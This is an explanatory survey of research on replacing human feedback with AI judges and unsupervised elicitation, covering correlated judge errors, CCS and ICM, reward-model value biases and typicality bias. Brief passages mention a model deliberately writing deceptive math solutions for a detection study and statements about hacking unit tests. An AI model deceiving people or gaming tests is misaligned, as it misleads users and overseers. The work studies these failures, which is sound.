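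I(L; θ | x, M) ≤ I(J, W; θ | x, M)

An AI judge's label can't contain more information about the human raters than the judge and its instructions do. If the judge is the pretrained model itself and the instructions add nothing about the raters, the label gives the model no new information about them. A judge trained with RLHF can pass on human judgments that the pretrained model never had.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o with human feedback, which is a serious problem for the comparisons that used them. When Dubois and colleagues replaced crowd workers with GPT-4, they replaced new human judgments with what GPT-4 had retained from older ones. PaLM 2 provides a better test, since the versions that Lee and colleagues used as judges had not been through reinforcement learning. They had been trained to follow instructions, though, so even the same-checkpoint experiment doesn't show what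 a model can do after pretraining alone.

The judge's instructions can also bring human information into its labels. Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts for judging summaries and used the one that agreed best with human labels. Choosing one of 11 prompts conveys only log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits, at most. The wording could convey more, because people can write down what they value, but here it seems to have mattered only slightly. A basic prompt that did little more than ask which summary was better reached 76.1% agreement, and the best prompt reached 78.0%. Most of the judge's ability to predict the raters must have come from its training.

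Lee and colleagues note that the judge's 78.0% is slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people on the same summary dataset. But they measured the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are presumably easier.

Their reward models provide evidence that the human labels did contain something extra. On new pairs that people had labeled, the reward models trained on human labels made better predictions in all three tasks:

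| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Difference in bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 0.09 |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 0.11 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 0.03 |

The last column assumes that each reward model is calibrated and equally confident about every pair. On that assumption, the extra information is up to about half of the 0.20 bits per comparison in the earlier worked example.

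Yet this information didn't lead evaluators to rate the final models higher. Some of it may have reflected habits of the original raters that the new evaluators didn't share. Reinforcement learning may also have failed to use it. On harmless dialogue, the less accurate reward model produced a model that gave harmless replies far more often, so a reward model's accuracy on the original raters' labels is a poor guide to the final result. A tie between two finished models therefore doesn't show that the labels used to train them contained the same information.

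Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. Evaluators found the resulting model no better than one trained on human labels alone. This is consistent with the AI labels mostly repeating what was in the human ones. The researchers think other ways of combining the labels might do better.

Results also depend on who does the scoring. Human scores reflect only the differences that evaluators notice and care about. An AI scorer may have learned its standards from human ratings, and it may share some biases with the AI judge that supplied the labels. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, any effect of shared biases should have favored the AI labels, so the human labels' lead on dialogue is more convincing.

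### Errors that AI judges share

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels helps with noise, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help with bias. If a judge always overrates long explanations, a reward model trained on a million of its labels will learn to overrate them too.

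An obvious solution is to combine judges from different companies and hope that their biases cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each example, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from their majority. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

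effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if φ is 1, they are worth one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The same measure gave 5.8 effective votes for human annotators.

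A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority vote in the main test would have been right about 94% of the time. Some examples are harder for all the judges, but Kohli estimates that this explains only about 7% of the shortfall in that test. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall in any test, even with access to the correct answers.

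*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar pattern in recent models. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. On all seven datasets with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels.

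The difference was especially large for HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement averaged 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with people. A program that gave every reply the same rating on a given criterion would have matched the human labels more often than any of these judges did.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. On six of the seven datasets, these judges all gave lower ratings on average than people did, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. This strictness cancels out in a preference comparison if it applies equally to both answers. The human labels were also noisy. On four of the six datasets with several raters, the judges agreed with the human labels slightly more than individual raters agreed with one another. However, Kohli's nine judges were also worth only 2.0 effective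 votes on a test of preference comparisons, where uniform strictness shouldn't matter.

Shared errors can also change a study's conclusions. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) used 20 combinations of models and prompts to label YouTube comments as rational or not. Most combinations matched the human labels about 85% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least 13 of the 20 combinations would have matched the human label on nearly every comment, but this happened for only about 80% of comments.

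The human labels showed no significant difference in rationality between replies to satirical and other videos. In all the AI labels, replies to satire were more rational, and for most combinations the result differed significantly from the human one. Choosing the AI labeler with the best standard score would have made the mismatch worse, because for rationality, higher-scoring labelers tended to be further from the human result.

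Asking people to check only the cases where judges are uncertain or disagree would miss many of the errors that judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that in the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 examples, and they were wrong on 29 of those.

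## Can a pretrained model label its own training data?

The judges in the label-swap experiments had all had some post-training, so their labels could pass on earlier human judgments. A pretrained model that labels its own training data avoids this problem, because its only new information about the raters comes from the instructions. If training on its labels works as well as training on human ones, the human labels added little that the test could detect. Researchers call this approach unsupervised elicitation, because it aims to bring out a model's existing knowledge without outside labels.

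### Looking for truth inside the network

An early method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer Yes and once with No. The model read both versions, and the researchers recorded the numbers in one of its layers. They subtracted the average for all the Yes versions from each Yes version, and did the same for No, so that the final word alone wouldn't separate them. Then they trained a probe, a small formula that turns these numbers into a probability p that a statement is true, to minimize

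(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers filled one model's prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

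The formula can't determine which group of statements is true, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. This uses only one bit of information from the test labels, but without it, a probe that scores 71% could just as easily score 29%. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, at least in principle.

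*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes a deeper problem. A probe can get a perfect score of zero on the formula by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. It only has to give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others. A good score is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

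In practice, the probes tended to pick up whatever feature of the prompts stood out most. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic test, each prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

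### How Internal Coherence Maximization chooses labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the researchers kept the logical rule and added a second requirement, that the labels should predict one another. Their method is called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), and they illustrate it with four statements that a model has to mark True or False:

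1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on the checks that code has to pass) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements. Logic requires statements 1 and 2 to have opposite labels, and likewise 3 and 4, which leaves four. Two of these mix up the concepts, for example by treating both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless. The other two keep the concepts separate, but one has every label backwards. The model prefers False, True, False, True because it has learned what "harmless" means. If the statements had said "harmful", the same model would presumably have preferred the opposite labels.

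ICM gives each set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. The pretrained model predicts each label from a prompt that contains all the other labeled examples, and P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to those labels. I(D) counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the score behaves.

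| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The last row has two contradictions, which the formula counts in both directions. It still gets the best score, because a model whose prompt contains only True labels will assign high probability to another True. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. Without any consistency rule, the search almost always gave every example in one of their datasets the same label, though it rarely did so in another.

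The search starts by assigning random labels to a few examples, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given all the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradiction this causes. The new label stays if it raises the score. It may also stay if it lowers the score, but this becomes less likely the larger the drop and the longer the search has run. The search can also return to earlier examples, so it can recover from a bad start. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. Researchers then fine-tune the pretrained model on the completed labels or put the labeled examples in its prompt.

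### How the labels compared with human ones

Wen and colleagues tested the method on pretrained Llama 3.1 models. The table shows the models' accuracy after training or prompting with different labels, and the accuracy of CCS probes. Gold labels are a test's official answers.

| Task | ICM | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
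| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | |

ICM's lead over the crowd workers on Alpaca is surprising, because people also decided what counted as correct. Noise in the human training labels may explain it. One person labeled each training comparison, while the test used the majority vote of four people. In AlpacaFarm, too, a single person often disagreed with the majority. A model that labels its own data can avoid some of this inconsistency, and so predict the majority slightly better than a model trained on individual choices.

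Models are much better than people at telling which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators chose correctly in only 60% of the test pairs, judged against what the bloggers had reported about themselves. The annotators' labels for the training examples were right just 53.8% of the time, so training on them could hardly have brought the model to 80%. It must have learned the relevant patterns during pretraining.

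Wen and colleagues also tested whether any labels as accurate as ICM's would have worked equally well. They randomly corrupted gold labels until their accuracy exactly matched that of ICM's labels. Prompts with ICM's labels worked substantially better than prompts with the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's mistakes are consistent with the model's own understanding of the task, whereas random mistakes follow no pattern.

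The most ambitious experiment was to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labeled which reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" in each of 5,000 pairs, using a version of ICM that replaces very long prompts with fine-tuning. A reward model trained on these labels then guided reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes. A second assistant was trained the same way, except that its reward model was trained on the kind of human labels Anthropic uses for its products. Claude 4 Opus's reward model gave the two assistants the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on math and code.

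The reward models were less evenly matched. With 5,000 pairs, human labels gave Claude 4 Sonnet the more accurate reward model on average. On two of the hardest parts of the test, where most reward models did little better than chance, the one trained on human labels reached 66%. As in Lee and colleagues' comparison, the finished models tied despite a difference between the labels.

The weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite result, with ICM slightly ahead. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that an assistant based on Haiku also beat its human-supervised counterpart. Human labels may help a stronger model more, even though it might be expected to need them less, because a weaker model may not be able to learn from the labels on hard problems.

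### How much simpler methods achieve

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. Their simplest method, putting two examples with random labels in the prompt, recovered 53–93% of the improvement that many gold-labeled examples gave over a prompt with no examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of gold-labeled examples.

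A random label contains no information about which reply is better, so a randomly labeled example can only show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. In the Alpaca prompts, then, the human labels contributed almost nothing beyond the format. On math, however, gold labels brought accuracy to about 68%, compared with about 61% for random labels.

The researchers closed most of the remaining gap by using the model's predictions from each round as examples for the next and making each round's predictions logically consistent. This recovered 83–100% of the improvement that gold labels give in prompts and 91–99% of the improvement they give in fine-tuning. The procedure never calculates the mutual predictability score, but it may increase it indirectly because each new label depends on earlier ones. In a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*,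 a commenter who had been replicating ICM also gives much of the credit to consistency, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the task descriptions.

Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the gold labels. The dataset asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. These four have the same gold label, so the rule forces the model to mark all of them true or all of them false. A model that knows London is a capital will then label Saint Petersburg correctly even if it doesn't know whether that city is one. Some of ICM's 90.9% may therefore come from labels it wasn't supposed to use. The rules for the other tasks don't have this problem.

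Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code with the original settings, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labeled 256 examples. Someone without gold labels wouldn't have known when to stop. One of Wen's coauthors had earlier replicated the main findings with separate code on a different model, so the method can work, but it seems fragile.

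Human labels appear to matter more on larger datasets. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The simple methods gained less, usually nothing, and some runs fell to nearly chance. ICM wasn't tested at this size. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger runs probably teach the model something new, while smaller ones mostly elicit what it already has. If so, a tie between the simple methods and gold labels at 2,000 examples doesn't show that another 28,000 gold labels would be redundant.

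### Why labels that fit together are often right

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains the success of these methods through compression. Labels, like the compressed training examples in the task-complexity experiments, take fewer bits to store when the model predicts them well. Qiu and colleagues call a set of labels coherent if it takes few bits to store when the model predicts each label from the ones before it. ICM's score differs slightly because the model predicts each label from all the others, but both measures favor labels that follow a pattern the model already knows.

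They illustrate this with an example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% never use it. Half of those 70% have mustard on burgers and, independently, half have ketchup on fries. For fries alone, a model that had learned these frequencies would answer ketchup, at 35%. But mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, or 1.74 bits, while mustard with ketchup has a probability of 17.5%, or 2.51 bits. Choosing the most likely combination of answers can therefore give different results from choosing the most likely answer to each question.

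Checking how well answers to related problems predict one another can help catch errors that look plausible one at a time. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard math problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters found the deceptive solutions more probable when it scored them individually, but the honest solutions to related problems predicted one another better than the deceptive ones did.

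But a set of labels can follow a pattern other than the truth. Qiu and colleagues say the missing supervision comes from the pretrained model, which learned from an enormous amount of human text, so they call the whole process semi-supervised. They also prove a worst-case guarantee on accuracy, which is stronger when the model is better at predicting the process behind the correct labels. The guarantee is very weak if the model has no basis for predicting what people want.

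### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built a task to show this limit. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which exactly one used the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one. The task description asked only which poem was better. ICM, using Llama 70B, did no better than chance.

The hidden rule is very simple. If the person's favorite word could equally well have been any of 1,000 words, identifying it would take about 10 bits, which a few dozen well-chosen comparisons or one sentence in the task description could easily supply. But the model has to get this information from the person. It can't work it out from the poems, however much it knows about poetry, because nothing connects this person's taste to the usual meaning of "better".

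Wen and colleagues say that the concept wasn't salient to the model. A salient concept is one that a pretrained model readily uses to sort examples without being taught to. Salience isn't the same as knowledge, since Llama 70B surely knows whether a poem mentions the sun. But unless we can measure salience before running the method, the term explains the failure only after the fact, because we could attribute any success or failure to how salient the concept was.

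### When another concept is more salient

In the poem test, the model had no way to know what people wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the prompt states the goal clearly but something else in the data stands out more. They tested CCS, other probes, and the technique of reusing a model's predictions as examples, which Shrivastava and colleagues had found about as accurate as ICM. They didn't test ICM itself, which is slow to run.

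In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer of one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points when they instead added punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its verb tense. The professor's opinion was presumably the most salient of the three changes.

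Another experiment used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. A statement's accuracy was uncorrelated with whether it was left-wing. The labels mostly followed political leaning when the prompt asked about it. But when the prompt asked about factual accuracy, the labels from nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Only certain combinations of probes avoided this, and they didn't do so reliably on other tasks.

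This failure is more worrying than the one with the poems, because a clear instruction didn't prevent it. It also weakens the idea that a model's most coherent set of labels will usually be the true one. But these experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, and a stronger model might follow the prompt better.

A small amount of human supervision sometimes helped, even when it came from an unrelated task. To detect malicious computer commands, Canavan and colleagues trained the unsupervised methods on data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, as might be the case in real use. None of these methods ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger ranked the safe sequence higher 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% of the time with the 8B model.

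### Moral and political judgments

Many of the judgments that developers collect from people concern values, where it is less clear what a correct label would be. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions using four pretrained models. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, matching or exceeding the accuracy of models fine-tuned on human labels.

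On a second set, ETHICS, the results depended on the type of question. For commonsense morality, which includes cases such as feeding expired meat to a neighbor's dog, ICM raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 67% to 96%. For utilitarian questions, accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%. One example is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if a little brother giggles throughout or if he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The scores may also be low because such rankings depend more on the rater's circumstances, which the model has no information about.

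In both collections, crowd workers decided what was correct. The workers for ETHICS came from the US, Canada and the UK, and the dataset excludes questions on which the workers disagreed too much. High accuracy therefore shows that a pretrained model can predict judgments widely shared among these workers. It doesn't show that the model would agree with people elsewhere, nor does it settle the excluded questions.

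ICM also cut the rate at which models failed to affirm the human rights of various groups, from 12.0% to 4.1%. This result is hard to interpret because the correct answer to every question was to affirm the right, and ICM is known to drift toward giving every example the same label, which is an advantage on such a test.

Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on a mix of math solutions and political opinions, such as how the law should treat gun ownership, which have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the math and give the opinions scores near the middle, but the methods were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the math. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their summary of the work, they report that when they reused the model's predictions as examples, it ended up marking all the politically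 liberal answers correct. A developer who trained on those labels would favor one political side without having consulted anyone.

### What people still supply

"No human labels" accurately describes how ICM labels its training examples, apart from the flaw in the TruthfulQA rule. People still contribute a lot by writing the task description, since the model's labels depend on it completely. "Helpful, harmless, and honest" is a short phrase, but it refers to concepts that appear in many contexts in the pretraining data. Such a phrase conveys what people want efficiently when the model already interprets the words as they do. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to write such principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

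People also choose the consistency rule and the examples. Without the rule that two replies can't each be better than the other, the Alpaca labels nearly always collapsed. In most of these tests, about half the examples were true and half were false, and nearly all had a definite answer. Shrivastava and colleagues describe these conditions as idealized. Someone collecting data for a new task may not know whether it meets them, and checking would usually require labels.

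Finally, people supplied most of the labels used for testing. The majority vote of four raters decided which Alpaca replies were better, and crowd workers decided which acts were wrong. The Claude 4 Opus reward model that scored the two assistants had presumably also learned from human judgments. These experiments can therefore show that human labels were largely redundant for training on a particular task, but only by relying on human judgments to test the results.

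For truthfulness, simple math and general helpfulness, the evidence that human labels are redundant is fairly strong, at least for the first couple of thousand labels. It doesn't extend to preferences that the task description leaves out, or to cases where a different concept is more salient. Developers would most like to use unsupervised elicitation on problems that people can't judge, and Canavan and colleagues warn that failures there could go unnoticed. In the poem experiment, the researchers had written the hidden preference themselves, so they could see that ICM had failed.

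## How much of what feedback seems to teach comes from pretraining?

A reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, so it has already learned from a great deal of text about what is good and bad before it is trained on human comparisons. Its scores therefore reflect both the raters' choices and what the model learned in pretraining. One way to separate the two is to train reward models on the same comparisons but from different starting models. Any systematic difference in their scores can't have come from the raters.

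### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences in one-word answers. They used exhaustive token search, which ranks every token in the vocabulary by the score a reward model gives it as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work with this method had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

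To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friends", concern relationships. Ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, each scored the dictionary's words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

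The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", which rules out the simpler explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

The differences were medium-sized, and communion ranked above agency in both families. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

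A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For example, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing, so this difference is hard to interpret as a value.

### Tracing the split to the language models

The same split appears in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues measured how probable each dictionary word was as the next word after each question. When the question asked for the best thing, the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 3B favored agency words and that of Gemma 2 2B favored communion words. The pattern again reversed for the worst thing.

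They also compared the two language models over the whole vocabulary by running the reweighting formula backwards. The formula gives the model that results from a starting model and a reward. Given any two models, one can instead solve for the reward that would turn one into the other:

r(x, y) = β × log(p_Llama(y | x) / p_Gemma(y | x)) + a constant for each question

On its own, this ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write. The researchers therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that only words at least one model might use could score far from zero. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the measure picked out all ten.

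In the comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

These whole-vocabulary comparisons used versions that Meta and Google had already post-trained, and the reward models started from such versions too. Some of the difference could come from the two companies' feedback data. But the purely pretrained versions show the same split between agency and communion, so pretraining probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

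### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

To see how the difference changed during training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same settings and comparisons for both. They drew the comparisons from two datasets. The choice of dataset had little effect, and the amount of data mattered more.

| Starting models | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
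|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | about 77,000 | Narrower, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | Mostly closed |
| Qwen, compared with Llama or Gemma | up to about 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, regularized | over 630,000 | Large |

In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The two models moved toward each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raising its scores for communion words such as "families". Qwen2.5-3B leaned even more toward communion than Gemma at the start, and training on the same 77,000 comparisons didn't reduce its distance from the others.

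The last row comes from reward models that another group trained with a different method. That method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, so it may also preserve the model's leanings. The result shows that the starting point can still matter after training on a very large number of comparisons, but it isn't a fair test of how much data ordinary training needs to overcome it.

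A hundred thousand comparisons is a lot for such a simple preference, but most of the information in them presumably concerns things like accuracy and tone. Probably few raters had to choose between freedom and love. The reward model still has to score such answers, and when the comparisons contain little relevant information, the score depends on what the language model learned during pretraining. The pretrained model again acts like a prior, which has the most influence when there is little evidence.

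Pretraining also influences the result of RLHF in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and the reward model inherits biases from the pretrained model it started from. Weakening the penalty would reduce only the first influence. If an assistant praises freedom more than love, its developer can't conclude that the raters preferred freedom.

One-word answers are a narrow test, though. A reward model might prefer "Freedom" to "Love" and still score two explanations of the moon landing exactly as its raters would. Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns, but those answers were also very short. The team didn't train any language models on these reward models' scores, so the effect on a finished assistant is still a prediction. The ten existing reward models had up to 27 billion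 parameters, but the controlled training runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The raters themselves may also favor what the pretrained model would have written anyway. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Since a pretrained model gives high probability to familiar text, its probabilities can serve as a measure of how typical an answer is. Leaving out noise, the researchers write the score that raters' choices imply as

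r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log p_old(y | x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the weight of the bias. If α is above zero, raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers more often than not.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer, meaning the one to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability, often had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

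One of two correct answers may be clearer or better organized, and a pretrained model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text could therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing.

Typicality also explains only a small part of what raters choose. *Verbalized Sampling* separately tested five pretrained models on four preference datasets, one of them labeled by GPT-4. The models assigned higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs. A predictor that is right 60% of the time removes only about 0.03 of the 1 bit of uncertainty in an even choice. Reward models trained on human comparisons usually do far better, so they must learn much more than which text is typical.

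### How a small bias can narrow a model's answers

Putting the biased score into the reweighting formula gives

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

The exponent is greater than one, so training exaggerates existing differences in probability. Suppose a pretrained model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With an exponent of 2, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. In extreme cases, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which researchers call mode collapse. In one of the paper's examples, a model responds to five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about the coffee getting mugged.

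The measured α doesn't fit directly into this formula because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For an answer of T tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(Tβ). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is about 2.1 for a five-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer. On these figures, typicality bias could greatly reduce the variety of very short answers but hardly affect that of long ones, unless the KL penalty is much weaker.

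Zhang and colleagues address this by asking a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. The table shows their diversity scores for three kinds of writing, averaged over a range of models.

| | One answer per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The post-trained models had evidently kept much of their variety. In one test, asking for a list of answers with their probabilities recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, as one would expect if feedback had mostly changed which answers come first. The list seems to matter more than the probabilities, since a plain list achieves between 59% and 89% of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did about as well as simply asking for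 all the answers.

Preference data probably isn't the only cause of the narrowing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories at every stage of training, and measured how well a pretrained model from the other family could predict each story. Training on example answers made OLMo-2's stories 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 25% less. This drop came before the training on preference comparisons, which didn't lower surprise any further, so typicality bias in those comparisons can't explain it.

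More training data can widen the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, and how often two people's answers do. On survey questions, answers from three of four post-trained models matched between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as people's did. After enough training on real survey responses, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' answers were too varied at first, and training reduced the variety toward the human level.

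Skobelev and colleagues trained on examples of what people wrote. Preference comparisons are different, because collecting more of them doesn't remove a bias that raters share.

### Whether AI judges share the taste

If AI judges also favored typical text, AI feedback could narrow a model's writing further. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether AI judges have this preference by also using the models from every stage of their two families as judges. Each judge read 200 pairs of stories by the other family and gave a probability that one was better. The researchers then estimated how much this probability depended on how predictable the stories were, controlling for length.

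Post-training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable writing. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data can't rule out growth of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2 slightly preferred predictable stories even before post-training, but Zephyr didn't.

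Before post-training, when asked which story was "more creative", both models nearly always chose a real story over the same words in random order. After post-training, every judge failed this check, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All of the judges passed when asked which story was better. Post-training had apparently changed how the models responded to the word "creative", which is a problem for any method that depends on a task description.

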